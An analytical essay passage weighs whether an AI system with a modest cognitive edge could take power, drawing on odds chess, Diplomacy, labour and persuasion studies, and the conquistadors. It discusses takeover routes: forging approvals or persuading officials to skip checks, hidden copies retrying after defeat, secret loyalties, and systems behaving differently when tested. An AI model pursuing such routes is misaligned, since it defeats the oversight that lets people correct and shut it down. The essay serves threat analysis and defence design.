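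Leela's edge also shrinks when an opponent can simplify the position. It usually wins by keeping the board complicated until the human makes a mistake. The players who beat it in Jerusalem traded into simpler winning endgames. According to Leela Chess Zero, all of them played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by another engine. Xiong also said that he had benefited from practicing with many fast games against the queen-odds version.

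Draws matter more in conquest than in chess, because a draw is enough for a state that only needs to survive. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found it fairly easy to draw by repeating moves, since Leela usually allowed this while it was still far behind, but a draw didn't help them win the prize. Scores that count a draw as half a point therefore overstate how often Leela's skill would be enough for conquest.

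These matches also don't measure ability apart from experience. The odds versions of Leela had played over a million games online by December 2025, and most use networks trained for games with missing pieces. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, so an engine has to learn a different way to play. Some of this learning carries over to other odds. The queen-for-knight version had no network of its own and used one trained for rook odds.

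The rate at which skill makes up for missing material in chess can't be extrapolated to Pizarro's conquest. On the traditional scale, each side starts with 39 points of material besides its king. The queen is worth nine, so an engine without one still has 77 percent of its opponent's material. Kaufman considers these values misleading at the start of a game, but on any sensible scale a missing queen is a small handicap compared with fighting an empire with 168 men. With only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces, the best engine would lose to an ordinary club player.

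Chess also leaves out most of the ways small forces have overcome large ones. Both players see the whole board, and neither can use captured pieces or persuade the other's pieces to change sides.

### Diplomacy and the value of allies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and can recruit each other's help. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so any of them can break a promise. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which can support one army or fleet. Most players start with three, and a player needs 18 to win outright. No player can reach 18 if the other six cooperate against them.

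In 2022 Meta built Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning system. Over 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than once. This showed that an AI system could do well in a game that depends on alliances. But Cicero both negotiated and chose its moves, so we cannot tell from these results how much of its success came from negotiating and how much from choosing better moves.

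General-purpose language models can now play the full game without such special construction. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested 16 of them and compared selected models by having each play France in 20 games against identical opponents. This isolates skill well because the starting position and the rivals stay the same. However, it can't measure the value of resources, because France always begins with the same forces.

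The scoring system also rewards survival, not just conquest. A model's score is the number of years it survives plus the number of supply centres it holds at the end, with a bonus for winning early. In a ten-year game, a cautious player that finishes with three centres would get 13 points, ten of them for surviving.

Researchers could adapt odds chess to Diplomacy by starting the better player with one or two supply centres instead of three and measuring how often it still won. Repeating the games without letting players talk would show how much of that player's advantage depended on negotiation. A fairly small model can finish a game for about $1, so a thousand games would cost about $1,000. The results would bear more directly on conquest than chess results do, because they would show whether skill helps a weak player find allies before the others unite against it.

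It would also help to know which kinds of negotiation work. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) sorts players' messages by tactic, compares humans with language models, and examines how the tactics relate to success. It notes that much earlier work on language models looked mainly at how games ended. A correlation between a tactic and success wouldn't prove that the tactic caused the success, because players who are already winning may negotiate differently.

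### Turning skill into money

A conqueror with few resources has to acquire more. The *Remote Labor Index* is the closest thing to a measure of whether AI can earn resources. It gives AI agents real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's page on the index, it contains 240 projects, which together are worth more than $140,000 and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good.

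When the *Remote Labor Index* paper appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model had reached 41.3 percent by the following November. Anthropic's previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent.

This increase could be enough for an agent to make a profit. The average project is worth about $583. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects with a budget of up to $150 for each. If clients had paid only for successful work, it would have earned about $92 per attempt, less than the $150 limit. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, an agent would earn about $241 per attempt, which is more than the limit. This rough calculation assumes that agents succeed as often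 on expensive projects as on cheap ones.

But some of the increase since 2025 came from better tools and larger budgets rather than more capable models. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety gave the models it tested up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. It also had a second agent criticise the work so that the first could revise it. A cleaner test would run old and new models under the same conditions.

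The index also leaves out much of what it takes to earn a living. Brand and Burnham (2026) stress in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. The agent doesn't have to find clients, win their trust or adapt when they change their minds. It also doesn't compete with thousands of copies of itself, which would push prices down. The money is hypothetical too, and real earnings would go to whoever ran the agent, unless the agent could keep them and decide how to spend them.

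### Turning skill into support

Conquerors also need people to help them. The evidence on whether AI can persuade people depends greatly on whether they have agreed to listen.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people who used a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some began using a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others kept the normal chatbot for eight more weeks, then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to change their minds.

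Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would shift about 1 percent of the votes and the open conversation about 21 percent.

The secret persuader had few chances to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had been in a conversation that mentioned it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40 percent of users never saw basic income mentioned. But the lack of chances explains only part of the weak result, because a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument. If the unexposed users didn't change their views at all, the average effect on the others was about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect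 of one open conversation.

When people do listen, AI can change what they do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some talked for about seven minutes with an AI that urged them to sign a real petition, while the control group discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

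The AI changed behaviour mostly among people who already supported the cause. Providing more information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. A would-be coalition builder may therefore not need to change anyone's mind. For example, Tlaxcala already wanted to defeat the Aztecs before Cortés arrived.

The effect on donations was much smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation behind the petition an average of £0.08 more of their bonus payment. At that rate, a million conversations would raise £80,000, and finding a million people willing to talk for seven minutes could easily cost more. Hackenburg and colleagues had to pay their participants, and they suggest that the difficulty of getting people to engage may limit AI persuasion more than the choice of technique does.

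These experiments also compare AI persuasion with no persuasion, whereas the replacement test requires a comparison with an ordinary human persuader in the same position. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer by including human advocates. But the humans appeared in 30- to 60-second videos while the chatbots could hold a conversation, so the format changed along with the persuader. A fairer test would give a skilled human the same chat window and amount of time.

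Signing a petition is also far easier than joining a dangerous cause, and nobody in the petition experiments argued for the other side. Someone building a coalition against a government would have to persuade people to take serious risks while the government used its own persuaders, human or AI, to keep them loyal.

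## Could a cognitive advantage let an AI system take power?

No experiment can test whether an AI system could build a coalition and take over a country, so people who want to know have turned to history. The conquistadors are the best-known example, and Kokotajlo's argument from them has four steps:

1. Forces of a few hundred or a thousand people have taken over large parts of the world within a few years.
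2. Their weapons and ships were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly better.
3. Some of their advantage came from strategy and diplomacy, such as knowing how to win allies and when they could get away with breaking a promise.
4. An AI system could have at least as large an advantage over people in strategy and diplomacy.

He concludes that takeover by an AI system with few resources is less implausible than many people think. In his view, the system would not need "god-like" technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. He also says the cases are only suggestive and prove nothing about AI.

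In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given four months later, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror gets people to obey by beating rivals in battle and by becoming the claimant everyone expects everyone else to follow. The conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle and some rivals change sides without a fight. This is a good description of Mexico, where the Tlaxcalans fought Cortés for three weeks and then joined him.

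One participant in the written discussion of the talk said that, from a list of Spanish equipment, they would have expected such a force to beat one about ten times its size, but it had beaten empires thousands of times larger. Another replied that multiplying strengths is the wrong approach. If each conquest helps with the next, then once an advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquest depends mostly on how much there is to conquer. The gambler's ruin model gives the same result for a conqueror that meets its opponents one at a time.

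### The disease objection

Critics of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, objected that epidemics had wrecked these societies, so their fall is weak evidence about strategy. Barnett accepted that small groups can take over large areas, but not that a small advantage is often enough by itself. In response, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

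Kokotajlo's best reply was that Albuquerque had no help from disease. He also argued that the Aztecs and Incas would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spaniards even if epidemics had cut their strength by 90 percent. Barnett thought a society that loses 90 percent of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than 90 percent. Kokotajlo answered that the first epidemics killed closer to half.

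Kokotajlo was right to withdraw his caveat about disease for Mexico. Cortés captured Moctezuma before smallpox arrived, and the disease later struck his allies as well as his enemies. The case for withdrawing it is weaker for Peru, where an epidemic may have caused the civil war that enabled Pizarro's conquest. A broader caveat should probably stay, which is that most of the rapid conquerors found their targets divided or exhausted. Kokotajlo points out that civil wars and rebellions are common, so an AI system might not have to wait long for one. But if a conquest depends on finding a divided enemy, the conqueror's skill doesn't fully explain it.

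Before reading the histories, he had published predictions about what he would find. He later scored them himself.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
| Disease killed allies and enemies of Cortés in numbers within a factor of ten | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
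| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Pizarro planned his strategy using Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |
| The Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |
| Steel armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses mattered most |

Publishing predictions in advance was good practice, because readers of a long history can easily find support for what they already believe. But many of the predictions were vague, and the person who scored them had an interest in the result. He scored them mainly from William Prescott's nineteenth-century history, whose influence Dyck wants historians to escape.

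Even by his own scoring, the predictions only partly support his third premise. He found that the Spaniards had better information, but he couldn't tell whether they were better diplomats. The Aztecs made mistakes, such as letting Cortés get close enough to seize their ruler, but he found it hard to say how unreasonable those decisions were at the time.

### Was the advantage intelligence?

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' better strategy came from experience, and that intelligence might substitute for experience. He adds that if he is wrong, and the conquerors had no advantage in cunning or experience, his conclusion is even stronger, apparently because an AI system would then need even less to succeed.

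This doesn't follow. If the Spaniards won without better strategy, they won because of something else, such as steel, horses or a sea route for reinforcements. An AI system whose only advantage was better strategy might lack what produced those victories.

The second premise is also doubtful, at least for Peru. The failed Inca siege of Cuzco points to a large Spanish advantage in weapons, although Kokotajlo notes in the talk that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that plenty of conquistadors died in battle. The larger the advantage in weapons was, the less we can learn from these conquests about what a modest advantage in planning can do. Albuquerque's victories are better evidence, since his opponents had guns too, but he took ports rather than large states.

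An AI system could replace some experience with reading. Pizarro could learn from Cortés and a few other captains, while a language model can learn from written accounts of thousands of wars, coups and negotiations. But reading isn't the same as practice, and even the chess engine Leela relied mostly on special training to play odds games. An AI system can practise persuasion and programming in its ordinary work, but it would have trouble secretly practising how to seize a country.

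### What the conquerors brought with them

The conquistadors started with few men but substantial other resources. Kokotajlo describes their campaigns as "non-state entities conquering states, so to speak", because Spain and Portugal sent only a tiny part of their strength. This is true of the soldiers, but the expeditions also had ocean-going ships, steel, gunpowder, a way of raising money, and methods that earlier captains had worked out in the Caribbean and around Africa. Temüjin started with much less, but his rise was much slower.

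This weakens the first premise as a claim about starting from nothing, but it may not weaken the comparison with AI, because a modern AI system also starts with a large inheritance. Companies spend enormous sums to train it, and its training data contain much of what people have written about science, war and politics.

The more important difference may be how easily the backers can stop what they started. The governor of Cuba sent an army after Cortés and still couldn't stop him. If an AI system runs on a company's own computers, the company can shut it down in seconds, as long as it notices the problem and still controls those computers.

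### Opponents who know what is coming

Atahualpa knew almost nothing about Spain when he met Pizarro. People today have warnings about AI in books, films and government reports, so they should be harder to surprise.

Kokotajlo himself offers Japan in the 1850s as an example. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government before an American fleet came to force the country to open its ports, and the man in charge stayed well away from the Americans. Japan then modernised its army and economy without falling under foreign rule. Kokotajlo doubts that this knowledge was the main reason, since Japan may also have been more united and the Americans less greedy.

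*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a layperson's comparison of several colonial encounters, similarly suggests that the Māori fared better than Aboriginal Australians partly because they quickly acquired firearms through trade, built strong fortifications and had leaders the British could negotiate with. The Māori kept more of their land and legal standing, though they still lost the vast majority of their land. The British also settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when violence against Aboriginal people had become a scandal, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from Māori resistance.

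A warning is useful only if people know how to respond. Moctezuma's messengers kept him well informed about Cortés from the start, but he still let the Spaniards into his capital. According to the same comparison, it is hard to say even with centuries of hindsight what he should have done instead. Killing the Spaniards might have brought a larger army, and allying with them early might have saved lives but meant giving up independence.

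People build the AI systems that might attack them and can test those systems thousands of times before giving them any power, an advantage the Aztecs and Incas did not have over the Spaniards. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) caution against relying too much on this advantage, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it.

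Forewarning could even encourage an AI system to act sooner. Rendall and colleagues describe a case where people fear that an AI system will gain power over them, and the system expects them to shut it down. Each side then has a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. A system that struck early would be weaker than one that waited, so people would be more likely to stop it.

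### How large an advantage?

Kokotajlo's argument is about a modest advantage. Some of the people who disagree about AI takeover are imagining a much larger one.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of experts. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated people working on one problem for ten years, using 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They stress that even such a system would not be omniscient or omnipotent, because physics and the difficulty of some computations would still limit it.

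Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the strongest position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They see intelligence as the source of humanity's power over other animals, and expect a superintelligence to have similar power over us. Citing them, Rendall and colleagues compare people who wonder whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If the comparison is fair, our failure to think of a way a superintelligence could win is only weak evidence that it couldn't. The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical, and argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence.

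Human dominance over gorillas shows that a large enough difference in intelligence can outweigh strength. It doesn't show that intelligence is enough without tools, since humans needed many generations of accumulated knowledge to dominate other animals. An AI system would inherit much of that knowledge but would still need to act on it. The conquests can't settle whether a cognitive advantage would let an AI system take power, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Incas, and no recorded war was between sides that differed in intelligence as much as people and gorillas do.

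The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the desire for power and the ability to get it as separate questions. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system that makes plans may seek it even if nobody intended this. But in his report on power-seeking AI, he thought people would more likely than not contain such systems, even after they had caused a trillion dollars of damage. He put the chance that they would go on to disempower humanity at that point at 40 percent.

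Kokotajlo thinks this figure is too low and attributes it to what he calls the "China argument". The argument is that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI system would have to be far more capable than the most capable person to do it.

The conquistadors' victories refute the claim that a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined. But the China argument is partly true, because other countries can see China growing and unite against it. In the gambler's ruin model, even a skilled conqueror had almost no chance once all its opponents fought together. So whether an AI system would face its opponents separately matters at least as much as how clever it is.

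In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change, rather than intelligence, will determine how soon it transforms society. If they are right, companies and governments will give AI systems authority slowly and have more time to build defences.

This is a good reason to expect the economy to change gradually, but a weaker reason to expect any takeover to be gradual. Pizarro didn't have to wait for Inca society to change, because he took over a working state. Slow adoption would still help by limiting how much authority AI systems hold when they first become capable of misusing it.

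### Luuk's model of intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to describe how intelligence turns into power. In his model, intelligence (I) is skill at choosing which ideas to test, given the same knowledge. Knowledge (K) is the relevant information a system can use without running experiments or gaining new permissions. Control (C) is the set of actions it is able and allowed to take. Each has a score from 0 to 1, and together they determine the system's impact:

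Impact = I × K × C + K × C + C

The first term represents new discoveries, the second represents the use of known methods, and the third represents what anyone with enough control could do. For example, an ordinary ruler who inherits a powerful state can do great harm without much intelligence or knowledge.

Control appears in every term, so doubling it doubles the impact. Because intelligence appears only in the first term, going from no intelligence to superintelligence raises the impact by half, from 2C to 3C, with full knowledge, and by less with less knowledge.

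The formula therefore can't be evidence that control matters more than intelligence, because it assumes this. Luuk says he means it as an accounting device rather than an exact law. The formula also describes a system's impact at a single moment, while a conqueror gradually gains control. Pizarro, for example, had almost no control over Peru when he landed.

Luuk considers this change separately and lists what a fast catastrophe would require. A superintelligent system must exist, and it must have the necessary knowledge or be able to get it quickly. It must then quickly use that knowledge to gain control, and misuse that control. Luuk argues that acquiring the knowledge and using it to gain control are often slow, because new knowledge about the physical world requires experiments and important actions require permission.

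### Why the speed-up has a limit

To estimate how much intelligence would help, Luuk simulated agents looking for useful ideas among many useless ones. An agent tests one idea at a time. With probability β (beta), its intelligence, it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random and finds a useful idea with probability r, the share of ideas that are useful. Its chance of success on the next test is

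β + (1 − β)r

Dividing the more intelligent agent's chance by the other agent's shows how much faster it finds its next useful idea. Suppose a superintelligent agent has a β of 0.9, an ordinary agent has a β of 0.1, and half of all ideas are useful. Their chances are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If 1 percent of ideas are useful, the superintelligent agent is 8.3 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, the speed-up approaches a maximum of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

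The simulation measured how long each agent took to make all the progress it could. One unit of time is the length of a digital test, and a physical experiment takes 100 units.

| Situation | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless ideas added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
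| Little knowledge, digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Little knowledge, physical experiments | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk thinks people who expect a sudden takeover face a dilemma. If useful ideas are easy to find, superintelligence has little to speed up. If they are hard to find, it helps a great deal, but every test in the physical world still takes time. He accepts that purely digital work is an exception, because tests there can be very fast.

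### Do the assumptions produce the limit?

The ninefold limit comes mainly from the scale Luuk chose for intelligence. Since β can't exceed 1, no agent, however intelligent, can be more than ten times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. But nobody has measured the β of a human scientist or general. If it were 0.01, the limit would be 100 times. The model's assumptions imply a limit, but they don't determine whether it is 10 times or 1,000.

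Another important assumption is that intelligence can't shorten a test. Suppose the superintelligent agent in the physical case uses its first two experiments, which take 200 units, to build an instrument that makes later experiments ten times faster. It would finish in about 280 units instead of 979, and would be more than 30 times as fast as the ordinary agent. Luuk replies that a new instrument also needs testing, which takes time. He is right, but the 200 units already include that time. He also acknowledges that his simulation leaves out such improvements.

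Each test in the model also gives a yes or no answer about a single idea, whereas real experiments can check many ideas at once. Luuk argues that better experiments would add little, because the best agent already wastes almost no tests. This holds only if each useful idea needs its own test. If one experiment could confirm ten ideas, even an agent that wasted no tests would finish much sooner. Running experiments in parallel could also save time, except where one experiment depends on the result of another.

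Finally, the model represents intelligence with a single number for choosing ideas. It leaves out the abilities that mattered most to the conquistadors, such as finding allies and deceiving opponents. Luuk discusses manipulation, but the simulated agents can't persuade anyone.

### What authorisation delays can do

Authorisation delays are the part of Luuk's model most relevant to takeover. In the digital case, ten of the ideas require approval that takes 20 times as long as a normal test. This reduces the superintelligent agent's speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that such barriers slow superintelligent agents disproportionately.

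The delays narrow the ratio between the two agents' times, but they add less time to the superintelligent agent's total (41 units) than to the ordinary agent's (56). The superintelligent agent's proportional slowdown is larger only because it was so fast before, and it still finishes first by a wide margin.

The simulated agents also always wait for permission and always get it. In reality, the barrier could be weaker than in the model, because an AI system might forge an approval or persuade an official to skip a step. It could also be stronger, because an official could refuse.

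The conquest of Peru shows why the design of such barriers matters. Pizarro gained a great deal by seizing one man whose orders armies obeyed. Luuk recommends requiring several independent people to approve important actions. Capturing or deceiving one person would then achieve much less. But he warns that companies have a commercial incentive to give AI systems more freedom and remove approvals that slow them down.

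### Copies, hardware and rivals

A comparison based on intelligence leaves out other differences between AI systems and conquistadors, some of which would make a takeover easier and some harder.

| | Conquistadors | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Adding forces | Ships brought more men over months | Can copy themselves wherever there are enough computers |
| Sharing experience | Conversation, letters and veterans | Can pass on records or whole memories |
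| Surviving defeat | A lost expedition was usually gone | A hidden copy could try again |
| Supplies | Seized food and treasure | Need chips, electricity and repairs that people provide |
| Rivals | Other captains and local rulers | Other AI systems, some working for the defenders |

Copying could make an early defeat much less damaging to an AI system. In the gambler's ruin model, a conqueror that starts with one unit and wins 60 percent of its battles fails two times out of three, usually early. If it could start again after every failure, five attempts would give it an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but they would not be, because people would learn from the first one. Identical copies also share weaknesses, so a method that caught one might catch them all.

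Genewein and colleagues list further advantages of digital systems, including faster thinking and larger memories. They also expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall by at least a factor of four each year if recent trends continue. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 or less in six years. Many more people could afford powerful systems, including people trying to defend against such systems.

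AI systems are harder to supply than Cortés's men were. His men could eat captured food, but an AI system needs working data centres, which people currently build, power and repair. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that sabotage or a missile strike could halt AI development at a data centre almost instantly. But they expect large data centres to become less essential as AI systems become more efficient and developers learn to spread the work across many places.

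People would also have to agree to turn off the computers. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Spreading copies would be difficult for a system that needs thousands of specialised chips. Persuasion is closer to the case of Atahualpa, who kept his armies from attacking because he hoped to buy his freedom.

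Rival AI systems could matter even more, because they could help people detect and resist an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer of a very capable system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A system may be strong enough to dominate today's AI but not a competitor only slightly behind it. Competitors can also catch up by stealing the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop theft by the most capable governments.

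These are good reasons to doubt that one company or country will dominate the others. They are less reassuring about AI takeover, because a stolen copy of a dangerous system is still dangerous and now also runs on another country's computers. Rival AI systems would also have to side with people to prevent a takeover. Kokotajlo points out that the conquistadors fought one another during their conquests and still ended up ruling the local population. He expects AI systems to be good at coordinating, and thinks they could take over even while competing fiercely. Whether they would do so depends on whether they would gain more from working with each other than from helping people, and the conquistadors' behaviour is weak evidence about that.

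### Does a widely used AI system start poor?

In his essay, Kokotajlo imagines a small AI system facing a much stronger world, as Pizarro faced the Incas. But more than a billion people now use AI, and many let it write code, read their messages and help them make decisions. A widely used system may own very little and still have access to a great deal that belongs to other people.

Suppose a system has a billion users and one in 100,000 would knowingly help it gain power. That would be 10,000 people, about 60 times the number of Pizarro's soldiers. They would be scattered around the world, and the company running the system might see its messages to them, so they wouldn't form an army. Rendall and colleagues also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI system could offer its source code, with instructions, to governments that have "little to lose and a lot to gain". Such a government would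 be in a position similar to Tlaxcala's before it joined Cortés.

This access differs from a conqueror's resources because users and companies can withdraw it, and because it is divided among systems that serve different people. Even copies of the same model usually work on separate tasks and may not share a plan. An AI system with a billion users therefore gains power from them only if many of its copies pursue the same aim and people don't notice in time.

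If they did, the takeover would look more like a betrayal by insiders, as at Plassey, than an invasion. An AI system that already ran part of a country's computer networks, factories or armed forces might not need to win any battles. For such a system, the history of coups could be a better guide than the history of small expeditions.

### People who seize power with AI

The first people to gain power through AI may be the ones who control it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might be able to seize power with little human support.

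Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. In each case, people supply the resources the AI system lacks. A president or the head of an AI company already has legal authority, money and access to computers, and the AI system adds planning and labour. Resources and skill would then multiply each other, as they did in Mexico.

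Such a coup would not show that cognitive superiority alone is enough to take power, because the leader would start with large resources. It might still end in AI takeover. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, but by then the advisers have become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress everyone else.

The Tlaxcalans also thought they were using a powerful ally against an old enemy. After the war they were treated better than most of their neighbours, but they still came under Spanish rule. A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems could be in a weaker position than Tlaxcala, which kept its own army.
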